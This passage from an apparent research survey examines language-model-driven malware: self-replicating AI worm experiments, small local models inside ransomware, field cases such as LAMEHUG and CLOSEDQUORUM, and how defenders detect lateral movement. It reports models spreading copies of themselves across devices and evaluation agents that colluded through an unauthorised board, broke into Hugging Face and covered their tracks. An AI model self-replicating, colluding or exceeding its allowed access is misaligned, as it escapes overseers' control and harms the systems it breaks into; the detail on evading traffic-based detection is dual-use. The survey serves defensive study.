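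Dividing a model in this way also creates constant traffic while the model is working. Each box held two of the model's layers, so every token had to pass through all 15 boxes in turn. Even at such a low speed, that means more than five transfers per second. All of this traffic would stay inside a home or office network if every box were there, but it would cross the internet if the boxes were in different homes.

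量子位 reports that the researchers estimated what Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices, could do with the model. In groups of 15, the devices could run about 133,000 copies at once, with the combined output of about 40 high-end GPUs. This estimate may be too high, because the test boxes shared one local network, while hijacked devices are scattered among households with slower connections between them. Groups of them might run well below even 0.39 tokens per second.

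In a separate replication test, the researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and instructed a model to spread across them. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. It installed an 8-billion-parameter model on each device rather than a copy of itself. The smaller models in the test could carry out individual steps but not the whole sequence, which suggests that the installed model could not have continued the spread alone.

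The researchers also left an access port on the devices without a password, so they describe their results as an upper bound (Saxton, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, 2026). Reuters likewise reports in *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) that the tests left out some security steps. Many cheap devices are this poorly protected, so the simplification is more realistic for them than it would be for a bank's servers, but the trials still provide little evidence about a worm's ability to break in.

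The strongest result for small models is that one with 9 billion parameters got another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Many of Palisade's runs failed at this step. When earlier copies left notes for later ones, success at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84%. A worm could send such notes with each new copy, passing on experience without the live exchanges that the Toronto copies used. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and think that a worm built on them would take days to double.

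### Where the model runs

The three studies supplied the model in different ways, and that largely determines what traffic a defender could look for.

| Experiment | Model that chose the steps | What reached a new machine | Traffic it depended on | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto, main runs | One open-weight model on a shared pool | The worm's program | Constant queries, shared passwords | Running on captured GPUs |
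| Palisade, Qwen models | The attacking server's own copy | Program and full weights | One very large transfer per copy | Finding targets |
| Anthropic, TV boxes | None, as there was no attack | Nothing, as researchers installed the parts | Constant transfers among 15 boxes | Any kind of spread |
| Anthropic, eight devices | GLM-5.2 | A separate, smaller model | Contact with GLM-5.2 | Self-replication by the installed model |

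An attacker who keeps the model in one place can spread small programs quickly, but those programs must keep querying it for instructions. Giving every copy its own model removes the queries, but each new copy then requires a transfer of many gigabytes and a machine that can run the model. Dividing the model among weak devices lets the worm use far more machines, though it creates the heaviest continuous traffic of the three designs. Smaller models would ease all of these constraints. An 8-billion-parameter model compressed to about 4 gigabytes would take about half a minute to send over a one-gigabit connection, but no model of that size has yet completed the whole sequence in these tests.

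The speeds are hard to compare. Palisade's chain made a copy every 54 minutes, while the Toronto worm made about three copies a day across the entire network. The Toronto worm was slower mainly because it had to find its own targets and work out different weaknesses on each. Its speed is the more realistic figure for a company network, although nobody was defending the test network.

None of the experiments included a defender, so none measured how soon one would have detected the worm from its traffic. Guan and colleagues plan to publish their test network but share the worm only with researchers they have vetted. The obvious next experiment is to run the worm again with endpoint detection on the machines, barriers between parts of the network, and a team trying to stop it.

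## Laboratory tests of small models inside malware on one machine

Malware that stays on one computer does not send copies of itself elsewhere, so it avoids most of the traffic that the laboratory worms produced. It still needs a language model to choose its steps, and most office computers cannot run the models those worms used. Between August 2025 and November 2026, six teams tested how such malware could use a language model, but only three ran the model on the computer under attack.

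### Three ways to obtain a model

An attacker can pack a model into the malware, have the malware download one, or use a model that is already on the victim's computer. Whether the first two are practical depends heavily on the model's size. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, a model with 1.5 billion parameters takes up 0.75 GB and one with 20 billion takes up 10 GB. Actual files are larger, partly because some parameters are usually stored at higher precision. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) used a 20-billion-parameter model that takes up about 14 GB.

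Malware that carries its model needs no connection after it arrives, so this method is the only one of the three that could work on any isolated computer with enough memory. Most recent computers could hold the 0.75 GB model, but the 14 GB model would nearly fill a computer with 16 GB of memory. Even the 0.75 GB model is too large to send through most email systems, though it fits easily on a USB drive. Defenders could notice an unusually large program, a jump in memory use and a processor that stays busy for no obvious reason.

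Downloading the model keeps the initial malware small but requires a connection at least once. At 100 megabits per second, 0.75 GB takes a minute and 14 GB takes about 19 minutes. A boundary sensor and the hosting website could both record the transfer, as with the Palisade copies that downloaded their weights. There may be no later traffic, so an organisation that deletes its flow records after 90 days could lose this evidence before anyone looks for it. Once running, a downloaded model leaves the same signs on the computer as one bundled with the malware.

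Malware doesn't need to bring a large model file if the computer already has a model. Developers often install open-weight models, and Microsoft supplies one with Copilot+ PCs, a class of Windows computers with AI chips. Google's Chrome browser can also download Gemini Nano, a 2 to 4 GB model, as Fleshman and Lucas (2026) describe in *Living off the Local Model*. But Chrome downloads it only when a website first tries to use it, so many computers that could run it may not have it yet.

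Defenders would have to look for an unfamiliar program using a legitimate model. They can also remove or disable models that nobody needs. Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Living Off the LLM* that a computer without a local model is immune to this method.

### Ransomware that writes its own code

The Ransomware 3.0 prototype, built at New York University, contains written instructions instead of most of its attack code. It sends the instructions to a model, which writes the code for each victim. The security company ESET at first mistook the prototype for criminal ransomware and named it PromptLock.

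Raz and colleagues tested two open-weight models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, on a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller. They prepared ten sets of files for each type of machine and hid ten sensitive files in each set. The smaller model identified 63% of the sensitive files and the larger one 69%. Both did much worse on the controller, where they identified 38% and 48%, perhaps because its critical files were technical settings rather than obviously private documents.

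The models almost always chose the action the researchers considered right for each machine, which was to steal files from the personal computer, encrypt them on the server and destroy them on the controller. The smaller model's code stole files in 50% of runs, encrypted them in 80% and destroyed them in 90%. For the larger model, the figures were 70%, 90% and 100%. But the smaller model's code followed the specified cipher correctly in only one of its eight successful encryption runs. Some errors of this kind could leave files unrecoverable even if the victim paid the ransom.

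The attack ran without an operator, but it needed a network connection because the models were on a separate server with two powerful graphics processors. The victim machines reached this server over a local network. They had 8, 4 and 4 GB of memory, so none could have held even the smaller model. Raz and colleagues also assumed that a real victim would have an internet connection.

The same qualification applies to the reported lack of detectable activity. In one closely monitored run, the prototype found nine of the ten sensitive files and encrypted all nine in about 80 seconds. It used less than 30 kilobytes per second of network traffic and showed none of the heavy disk activity typical of ransomware. But encrypting nine files takes little disk activity whether a person or a model selects them, and the model's heavy computing took place on the other server. If the model had run on the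 victim's machine, the processor and memory readings would have been very different.

*Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) describes a later experiment that used the connection to the model to stop this kind of attack. The test used 288 files, some with hidden markers in their text, and all requests to the model passed through a checkpoint that could recognise the markers. When the ransomware submitted marked text, the checkpoint rejected all its further requests and the attack ended. Malware with a local model would bypass such a checkpoint unless the defender had also put one in front of that model.

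### Models small enough to carry

*From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (Hortea, Romano and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models that malware might realistically carry, with between 20 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Each model had to write a backdoor and a program that lists the files on a computer, both in Python, a very common language, and in Lua, a less common one.

Given a plain request, the largest model wrote a working Python file-lister on 18% of first attempts and a working Python backdoor on 1%. Models with fewer than 300 million parameters failed at every task. When the researchers replaced the request with step-by-step instructions and added examples, the largest model almost always produced at least one working program in five attempts, for both tasks and in both languages. The same instructions made the next-largest model worse at writing the Python file-lister.

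The near-perfect scores overstate what the model could do alone. The step-by-step instructions already contained the program's logic, so a person had done most of the design. Counting success over five attempts also assumes that the malware can identify which attempt worked, but the researchers had written the tests that identified it. Without examples, the Python backdoor worked on the first attempt 12% of the time and at least once in five attempts 43% of the time.

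An attacker could write a file-listing program by hand in a few kilobytes. Generating it with a 0.75 GB model instead means the code can differ on every victim's machine, which makes it harder to recognise by a fixed pattern. Hortea and colleagues conclude that models of this size are not yet reliable enough to replace handwritten malware.

The researchers also ran the models uncompressed, on a server with a 32 GB graphics processor. The largest model needs about 3 GB at 16 bits per parameter. The study does not show whether it would work as well after compression to 0.75 GB. The researchers did not put a model inside malware or test whether security software would notice it. They suggest that defenders look for unusual memory use, sustained processor load and repeated cycles in which a program writes code, runs it, fails and tries again.

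A larger model did little better at choosing its own steps. *Tiny Enough to Break In* (You, Adavelly and colleagues, 2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model on breaking into a deliberately vulnerable training machine. The model ran on the attacker's side, so the experiment tested its decisions, not malware on a victim's computer. It completed 6 of 55 tasks (10.9%) over three runs averaging about four minutes each.

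The model succeeded against the same two services every time, and in both cases the evidence made one action obvious. One service was a command prompt open to anyone who connected. A conventional program written by the researchers had already scanned the machine and ranked that service first. You et al. acknowledge that this program might have succeeded just as often without the model, but they did not test that. Guides to attacking the practice machine are also common online, so the model may have reproduced answers from its training data.

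When an attack failed, the model often retried nearly the same command. The controlling program easily detected this repetition, and security software that records sequences of commands might too. The study's memory figure of 35 to 47 megabytes covers only the controlling program, so it does not show that a model could run unnoticed.

### Models already on the computer

Oesch and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory built a script that looks for an installed model and prompts it to write the script's missing parts. In their demonstration, a small version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote code that deleted files from an AI training dataset and ran again whenever the computer restarted. The researchers decided beforehand what each part should do. They report no success rate, hardware requirements or detection test, so the demonstration shows only that the method can work.

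The security company Dreadnode built a prototype that left more of the decisions to a model. It used Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters and takes up about 1.9 GB at 4 bits per parameter. The model had to find a badly configured Windows service, use it to gain administrator rights and create a file as proof. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 432*, quotes the developer's conclusion that such malware is "not only possible but fairly straightforward to implement".

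That conclusion is based on one task that took a lot of preparation. The developer wrote special tools for the model and used a much stronger model, Claude, to refine its instructions. The developer said the technique was limited to Copilot+ PCs and high-end workstations, such as the gaming desktop used for the test. A gaming desktop doesn't normally come with Phi-3-mini, so the developer had probably installed it. The prototype shows what malware could do with a model already on the machine, but the test didn't measure how often malware would find one.

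Fleshman and Lucas provide the best evidence so far. They used Gemini Nano on a laptop with an 8 GB graphics processor, where it took up about 3 GB of graphics memory and answered in 1.4 seconds. Without the graphics processor, an answer took 3.7 seconds. The model had to read a password from a photograph of a desk, open an encrypted archive, find which of five files contained a private key, and copy that file to another folder.

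With only a general goal, the model completed the operation in 60% of trials. With a numbered plan written by the researchers and a checklist of finished steps, it succeeded in 41 of 50 (82%). In seven of the nine failures it ran out of steps, mostly after misreading the password, and in the other two it copied the wrong file. The photograph was artificial and the archive very small, but a model running on the laptop made every decision, and the trials produced no network traffic.

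The model also caught 93% of files that contained passwords or keys. In a test where half the files contained secrets and the rest were ordinary program files, one in ten of the files it flagged was a false alarm, which implies that it wrongly flags about 10% of harmless files. On a normal computer, a far smaller share of files contain secrets. If 10 of 10,000 files did, the model would find about nine of them and raise roughly 1,000 false alarms. Checking all 10,000 at 1.4 seconds each would take nearly four hours, or more than ten without the graphics processor. An attacker could shorten the search by checking only folders likely to hold secrets, but a thorough search would put a long and noticeable load on the machine.

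### How isolated the tests were

Hortea and colleagues describe malware that could operate in "complete isolation". No test has yet shown malware carrying its own model onto a disconnected computer and completing an attack there.

| Study | Model | Where it ran | Main result | Test against security software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raz and colleagues | 20 and 120 billion parameters | Separate server | Encrypted files in 80% and 90% of runs | None |
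| Oesch and colleagues | Small Gemma 3 | Target computer | One demonstration | None |
| Dreadnode, in Clark | 3.8 billion parameters | Gaming desktop | One demonstration | None reported |
| You and colleagues | 8 billion parameters | Attacker's side | 6 of 55 tasks | None |
| Hortea and colleagues | Up to 1.5 billion parameters | Separate server | Near-perfect in five attempts, with detailed instructions | None |
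| Fleshman and Lucas | Gemini Nano, 2–4 GB | Laptop | 41 of 50 trials, with a written plan | Windows Defender, mixed result |

In all six studies, people chose the goal and built the tools before the test began, and in most they also fixed the order of the steps. Stuxnet's developers had to prepare in much the same way. A model helps when developers cannot know the details in advance, such as which of several files holds a private key. Fixed rules handle that kind of judgement badly, and even a browser's built-in model handled it fairly well.

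It is still largely unknown whether security software would catch such malware. Windows Defender flagged one version of Fleshman and Lucas's program because it resembled a known attack toolkit, but missed a simpler version. This evidence comes from one product on one laptop, with no security team watching for alerts.

Judging programs only by their behaviour may also cause many false alarms on computers where people use AI tools. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested ways to find AI agents that employees run without permission. Two rules based only on behaviour flagged every harmless program that they had designed to act like an agent. Their own detector avoided this largely by identifying the outside AI service that a program contacted, a clue that is missing when the model runs locally.

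The most successful offline test also stopped before the theft was complete, with the private key in another folder on the same laptop.

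## What malicious use of language models looks like in the field

As of early December 2026, malware does not appear to have run its own language model on a victim's computer in any publicly confirmed attack. Fleshman and Lucas, among others, have built prototypes, but *AI Malware*, a review of cases up to late 2025 by the security company Recorded Future, found no real malware that brought its own model. Most of the malware it covered queried a model on someone else's server. Attackers have since handed much more of the work to models, but the best-documented cases still relied on outside connections.

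*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a remote-access program inside model files and later altered the files so that the model would print a command to unpack it. People may well have run these models locally, but this is not the missing case of a malicious agent that works without command and control. The model only repeated text that the attacker had planted, and the hidden program existed to give a person control of the machine. The "victims" in the title are 2,428 downloads, and some of those users may never have run the command. A network sensor could have recorded both the download and the hidden program's contact with its operator.

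### Malware that queried a remote model

CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, identified the malware LAMEHUG in July 2025. It arrived in phishing emails, disguised as an image generator or an official document. It sent prompts to an open-weight Qwen model on Hugging Face and ran the commands the model returned. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), which calls the malware PROMPTSTEAL, attributes it to APT28, a group backed by the Russian government. LAMEHUG was the first malware Google had seen query a language model in a live operation.

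LAMEHUG's author had already chosen two tasks, collecting system information and copying documents, so the language model only had to turn them into Windows commands. Splunk's *From Prompt to Payload* describes how the company's researchers intercepted the model's answers, which used ordinary administrative tools. A short handwritten script could have done the same job, but the attackers may have used a model to keep the commands out of the file, where antivirus software could have recognised them.

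As Google Cloud notes, malware such as LAMEHUG takes commands from AI models instead of traditional control servers, but LAMEHUG still sent stolen data to a server the attackers controlled. One sample contained that server's address, username and password, which gave investigators a direct lead.

The malware's queries were a second outside connection. Splunk recommends an alert when a program such as Python or PowerShell looks up the Hugging Face address that handles them. This alert would be a strong signal in a ministry's accounts department, but developers at a software company might trigger it routinely. Google thinks the attackers used stolen access tokens, so cancelling the tokens would have left the malware without commands until the attackers supplied new tokens.

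Google's report covers four other malware families. Criminals or spies had used two of them, FRUITSHELL and QUIETVAULT, in real operations. FRUITSHELL opens an ordinary connection to a control server and lets a person run commands. Its only AI feature is text meant to mislead security tools that use language models. QUIETVAULT stole developers' passwords and access tokens.

The remaining two were experimental. PROMPTLOCK was the New York University prototype, and an ESET researcher told CyberScoop that ESET had found no sign of attackers using it. PROMPTFLUX prompted Google's Gemini model to rewrite the malware's code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. It also tried to copy itself to removable drives and shared folders, but Google judged that it could not yet compromise a network.

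One version of PROMPTFLUX was supposed to rewrite itself every hour. An infected machine that stayed on would therefore have queried Gemini about 24 times a day at regular intervals, like a beacon. The timing would have looked suspicious, but many ordinary programs contact Google, so the destination would not have stood out. Google was in a better position to act because the malware used its service, and the company disabled the accounts and other assets involved.

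CLOSEDQUORUM comes closer to malware without an operator. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026), a report from Cisco's Talos research group, describes it as a Windows program designed to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The program has up to four commercial models vote on its next action, then carries out the winning choice. The attacker does not have to send commands or run a server to issue them.

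The models chose from a short list of actions that the developer had written. According to Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026), the options included stealing data, hiding code inside another program, and surviving a restart. The list also included moving to other machines, but the sample lacked the code for it. If no model gave a usable answer, the malware waited and tried again. The providers could therefore have stalled it by cancelling its access keys.

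Talos has not confirmed that anyone used CLOSEDQUORUM against a victim. The public version contained placeholder keys, so the researchers worked out its behaviour mainly from the code and never watched a complete attack. They used traces in the file to connect its developer to posts on criminal forums about stolen payment cards.

Fetterman advises defenders to look for combinations of behaviour. Plenty of legitimate programs contact one AI provider, but few contact several while also reading the part of Windows memory that holds login details. That advice would be less useful against an agent that uses a local model, because defenders could look only for the memory access.

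### Control channels disguised as AI traffic

In two other cases, the malware contacted what looked like an AI service, but a person was sending the commands. Decipher's *Google* (2025) reports that Microsoft researchers found the SesameOp backdoor while investigating an incident in July 2025. SesameOp collected its commands from OpenAI's Assistants service, which developers use to build chatbots. The attackers used the service as a dead drop, much as Airstalk used a device management system. Investigators found no sign that the attackers' account had used a model, and OpenAI disabled the account's access key.

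SesameOp's connections to OpenAI could have revealed it, especially on a server that nobody had reason to use for a chatbot. To detect it, a firm whose own software relied on OpenAI would have had to notice which program was making the requests.

Akamai, a company that delivers and protects web traffic, found malware that used an imitation AI service. The malware first tried to reach a fixed internet address. If that failed, it contacted a server hosted by the Chinese cloud provider Tencent, using a web path normally used for chatbot requests. Its operator could then run commands, take screenshots and copy files.

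The malware's disguise was poor because its requests had none of the usual parts of a chatbot request, which include an access token, the name of a model and a list of messages. Akamai compared them with traffic to 151 chatbot addresses in its customers' data and found that the genuine requests all followed a similar format. A defender who inspected the contents of the requests could have noticed the difference, but flow records would not have shown it. Akamai found the malware by searching for suspicious files rather than by examining its traffic, and VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, had already marked the file as malicious.

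A rule that allowed only approved AI services should have blocked the Tencent address. It might not have stopped SesameOp, because many organisations would have approved OpenAI.

### People directing agents

The most capable attacks in the field use agents that run outside the victim's network. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a suspected state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out much of an espionage campaign. According to Recorded Future, Anthropic attributed the campaign to Chinese state actors. Recorded Future calls it the only case it reviewed in which AI coordinated several stages of an attack, but notes critics' objection that people still did about 10% of the work.

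Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations from December 2025 to August 2026, says that every class of attacker the company investigated had since adopted this approach. Agents carried out or coordinated most of the operations in the report, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

A Russian espionage group that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard ran one of these operations, targeting more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group's agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. People stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions.

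That group still needed domains, hosting and control channels, and its agents watched those channels for newly infected machines. Defenders could have looked for the same traffic. If agents set up new servers quickly, lists of known addresses would go out of date sooner, but each infected machine would still have to contact a server.

Anthropic also describes suspected members of the ShinyHunters extortion network. In one operation, agents did nearly all the work of extracting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 companies in about 34 hours. The attackers also stole AI access keys and used one for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. The key's owner might have noticed queries it had not made. One member exposed a server's address and several access tokens for Telegram, the messaging service his tools used to send him stolen passwords.

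In the November edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". Its main example was exploit_agent, a system that examined software updates to find the flaws they fixed, wrote attacks on those flaws and tried them on computers without the updates. Matthews (2026) reports in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that no hacker had to direct each step.

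Google's researchers found exploit_agent on an exposed server that also held data stolen from victims. They concluded that its operator was interested in French websites. Free Press Journal's *Google Says 'Era Of Autonomous Attacks Has Arrived'* adds that clues in Russian suggested the operator spoke the language. Google did not disclose how many attacks had succeeded.

Attacks described as "autonomous" here can still involve a human operator. Mancini's article *Google* (The Hill, 2026) reports that Google's analysts believe attacks have reached "Stage 5", at which AI carries out several parts of an attack with at least one human operator involved. That describes a person supervising agents, which is very different from malware that nobody can contact.

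The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* describes an attacker who used a leaked access token to set up AI services and powerful computers in a victim's cloud account, then tried to obtain more graphics processors. Queries sent from that account could look like the victim's own. But the attacker was still directing the intrusion. The victim could also have noticed the charges, since a cloud provider normally records and bills for new machines.

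### Worms that used public services

Malware doesn't need a language model to operate without its own control server. Shai-Hulud, a worm that appeared in September 2025, infected hundreds of packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript software. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for passwords and access tokens and published them on GitHub, a site where developers share code. It then used any npm tokens it had found to release infected versions of the developer's own packages.

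The worm spread without commands from an operator, but it needed constant access to npm and GitHub. Both companies could remove what it had published and cancel stolen tokens. The stolen data was also public, so researchers could find victims by searching GitHub, without a sinkhole. Other criminals could run the same search.

A second version followed in November 2025. It also registered infected machines with GitHub as computers that could run jobs, which let outsiders send them commands. This made it less independent than the original, although it still used a public service instead of the attackers' own server.

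QUIETVAULT used GitHub in a similar way, publishing stolen tokens in public repositories. It also prompted AI tools already installed on developers' machines to search for more secrets. Those tools run locally, but Recorded Future notes that the models behind such tools may be remote. If so, the AI provider would receive the search instructions and could notice the same wording coming from many customers.

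### Agents that nobody sent

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face without a human ordering it. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

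This is the clearest case so far of a real break-in without an operator, but the agents ran on OpenAI's computers and had to reach Hugging Face over a network, unlike malware that runs on its victim's machines. Mancini writes that they covered their tracks, yet their communications left enough records for METR to reconstruct much of what happened. OpenAI could also examine the computers they ran on. Investigators would have neither advantage if agents ran only on a victim's machines and altered the records there.

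| Case | Where the model ran | Who chose the steps | Outside connection that exposed it or could have |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG | Hugging Face | The author; a model wrote the commands | Queries to Hugging Face, data sent to a control server |
| PROMPTFLUX | Google | The author; a model rewrote the code | Queries to Gemini |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | Up to four AI providers | The models, from a fixed list | Queries to several providers |
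| SesameOp | No model found | An operator | Contact with OpenAI |
| Akamai sample | No model found | An operator | Malformed requests to a cloud server |
| Campaigns Anthropic reported | Anthropic | People chose targets, Claude carried out most steps | Use of Claude, contact with the attackers' servers |
| exploit_agent | The agent was on the attacker's server | The agent, with a person involved | The exposed server |
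| Shai-Hulud | No model | The author, in advance | Uploads to GitHub and npm |
| QUIETVAULT | Probably remote, through tools on the victim's machine | The author; an AI tool searched for secrets | Uploads to GitHub, queries from the AI tools |
| Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI | The agents | Connections from OpenAI's computers |

### What field reports would miss

Every case in the table involved an outside connection, which is unsurprising because companies often learn about attacks through such connections. Anthropic can detect misuse of Claude but not of an open-weight model on someone else's hardware. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* draws on Mandiant's investigations and the group's own research as well as activity on Gemini. But malware with a local model would produce no record at any AI provider, and security companies would probably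 miss it too if it stayed on an isolated network.

Counts of AI malware measure different things, so they can't show how common it is. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Arctic Wolf found more than 22,000 files in malware collections that matched its rules for signs of AI. Many such signs suggest only that someone used AI to write the code. For *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked for 405 AI-linked files on customers' computers and found only 12. Most were versions of FunkSec, ransomware whose developers probably used AI to write some of the code. Unit 42 does not describe any of the 12 as using a model while running.

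Unit 42 concludes that most AI malware never leaves research collections and that ordinary security products catch the rest. This is reassuring about the files it examined, but its records from customers' computers end in June 2025, the month before CERT-UA identified LAMEHUG, so they provide almost no evidence about 2026. Unit 42 also searched for exact copies of known files, which would miss a program that rewrites itself on every machine, as PROMPTFLUX was meant to do.

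Analysts can also examine malware and miss AI's role in it. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) describes VoidLink, a set of malicious tools that experts first thought a coordinated team had made. One developer had built it with a commercial AI coding tool, and only a security mistake revealed this. A model packed inside malware would be much harder to miss because of its size, but analysts would first need a copy of the malware.

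Security companies have a strong commercial incentive to publicise any malware they find that runs its own model. Recorded Future counted four reports between July and November 2025 that announced some kind of "first-ever" AI malware, several of which described prototypes. If criminals were widely using malware that runs its own model on ordinary office computers, one of these companies would probably have obtained a copy by now.

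The same reasoning is much weaker for a few targeted attacks. If *n* attacks have taken place, each with an independent probability *p* of becoming public, the probability that all of them remain unknown is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For ten attacks, that is about 0.1% if the targets are well-monitored companies and *p* is 50%, but about 60% if they are isolated networks and *p* is 5%.

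## How well defenders can detect an intrusion without outside traffic

Whether an attack on an isolated network becomes public depends largely on whether the victim notices it. Malware that sends nothing out still has to run programs and read files, and to spread, it has to connect to other machines. These actions can leave records inside the organisation.

In *APTInvestBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much missing log records hurt an investigation. They reconstructed 56 attacks, with 16.4 million log records, and had eleven language models investigate them under seven logging conditions. On average, the models gathered enough evidence for 44.3% of the attackers' actions that the logs could reveal. When the models had only the logs from individual machines instead of the full set, that share fell by just 1.6 percentage points.

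The drop was small, but results varied a lot. Of the actions a model had documented with full logs, 35.5% were no longer adequately supported when it had only the machines' logs. Those logs still contained the evidence, but the models didn't find it reliably. Each investigation also began with a lead, and an organisation without a beacon to follow needs another source of leads.

### Connections to other machines

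Malware that looks for victims by trying one address after another soon reaches addresses where no machine answers. In *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004) built a detector based on this pattern, the threshold random walk. It records whether each source's first attempt to connect to each machine succeeds, and ignores later attempts.

Suppose first contacts succeed 80% of the time for a harmless source and 20% of the time for a scanner. A failure is then 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as likely to come from a scanner, so each failure multiplies the odds of scanning by 4. Each success divides them by 4. The detector keeps a running product of these ratios:

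Λ = ∏ *P*(*Y*ᵢ | scanner) / *P*(*Y*ᵢ | harmless)

Here *Y*ᵢ is the result of the source's *i*th first contact, and Λ starts at 1. The upper threshold is the detection rate the defender wants divided by the acceptable false-alarm rate, so rates of 99% and 1% give a threshold of 99. Three failures in a row raise Λ to 64, and a fourth raises it to 256, which triggers the alarm. If Λ falls to 1/99, the detector classifies the source as harmless.

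Jung and colleagues tested the method on a day of traffic from each of two research laboratories in California. At the larger one, with about 6,000 computers, it caught all 122 scanners that the existing detection system had flagged. It needed four contacts on average, compared with 21 for the existing system. It also flagged 33 of 2,811 harmless sources (1.2%), and 29 of those were web crawlers or proxies, which pass on other people's requests. At the smaller laboratory, it caught all seven known scanners and flagged none of 96 harmless sources. These counts leave out sources that contacted fewer than four machines.

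The reported false-alarm rate is probably too low. Nobody knew for certain which sources were harmless, so the researchers sorted the unlabelled ones by how often their connections failed, which is also what the detector measures. They acknowledged that this was nearly circular.

The original detector monitored outside machines that contacted a site. *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections* (Schechter, Jung and Berger, 2004) adapted it to find infected machines inside a network and combined it with a limit on how fast a machine can make new connections. *On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms* (Jung, Milito and Paxson, 2008) added a test based on the rate of new connections, which suits worms that spread quickly.

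Networks have also become less predictable. Alsaleh and van Oorschot point out in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* that machines and services now come and go, so harmless contacts can fail too. If only 60% of harmless first contacts succeeded, each failure would only double the odds that the source was scanning, and the detector would need seven failures in a row instead of four.

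The detector relies on attackers failing often because they know little about the network. That fits a scanning worm better than a slow, selective agent, which can learn which other machines exist by reading saved logins and address lists on its first machine. Jung and colleagues calculated that the detector needs 5.4 contacts on average to catch a scanner that succeeds 20% of the time, but 11.8 for one that succeeds 40% of the time. With their settings, a source that succeeds more often than it fails will eventually look harmless.

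Slowness matters less because the detector counts contacts rather than time. But it has to keep its record of each source for long enough, and the source has to make enough contacts. In the one-day test, the detector could not classify 11 of 83 web worms because they contacted too few machines. The Toronto worm made about 66 attacks per week from about 21 machines, or roughly three per machine each week. Its targets all existed, and the detector counts a connection to a working service as a success even if the break-in then fails.

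### Logins that don't fit

An agent that uses stolen passwords to move between machines may make few failed connections, but it still has to log in. *Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021) looked for sequences of logins in which a user switches to an account that isn't theirs and reaches a machine that their own account could not have entered. For example, an engineer's laptop might connect to a shared server, from which an administrator's account then logs in to the machine that manages everyone's passwords.

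The logs often don't show which earlier login led to a later one. In those cases, Hopper ranks the possible login sequences by how rare they are and raises an alarm only for the rarest, within a daily limit that the security team chooses.

The researchers tested Hopper on 15 months of login records from Dropbox, the file-storage company. They started with more than 780 million logins and removed those that gave nobody meaningful access, such as printing jobs and routine automation, which left 3.5 million. They then added 326 simulated attacks. Hopper detected 308 of the simulations and a real exercise by Dropbox's professional attack team, a detection rate of 94.5%, with about nine false alarms per day. The best earlier method produced nearly eight times as many false alarms when set to detect the same number of attacks.

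Nine alarms a day is few enough for a small team to check. Half of the 18 misses came from errors in the company's records, such as a laptop listed under the wrong owner. Hopper would have caught the other nine if the daily limit for ambiguous cases had been 11 alarms instead of five.

Ho and colleagues designed Hopper to detect attackers who move between machines by hand, and explicitly excluded malware that spreads by itself. The two features should still appear when an agent uses a stolen administrator's password, because they depend on the access it gains, not on whether a person is carrying out the attack. But an agent that enters a machine through a software flaw may not produce a login. The Toronto worm used both routes, so Hopper might have recorded part of its spread.

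*On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors* (Larroche, 2026), a more recent study for France's national cybersecurity agency, retested three widely cited detectors, with much less encouraging results. One data set came from Los Alamos National Laboratory's network of about 16,000 machines. The test portion contained 370 million logins, of which hired attackers had made 702, or about one in 526,000.

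The best detector originally scored 32 out of 100 for average precision, the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over all sensitivity levels. In the retest it scored 0.09, or about one correct alarm in 1,100. On a simulated company network built for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, its score fell from 81 to 3.4 for all malicious activity and to 0.01 for lateral movement alone.

Larroche traces much of the gap to how earlier researchers prepared the data. Some removed harmless logins that a real defender would have to examine. Others labeled all traffic from a compromised machine as an attack, so a false alarm about ordinary traffic could count as a correct detection.

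Some measures can also make a detector look more useful than it is. On the Los Alamos data, the same detector would rank a random malicious login above a random harmless one 98% of the time. But if it wrongly flagged even 1% of 370 million logins, analysts would face 3.7 million false alarms.

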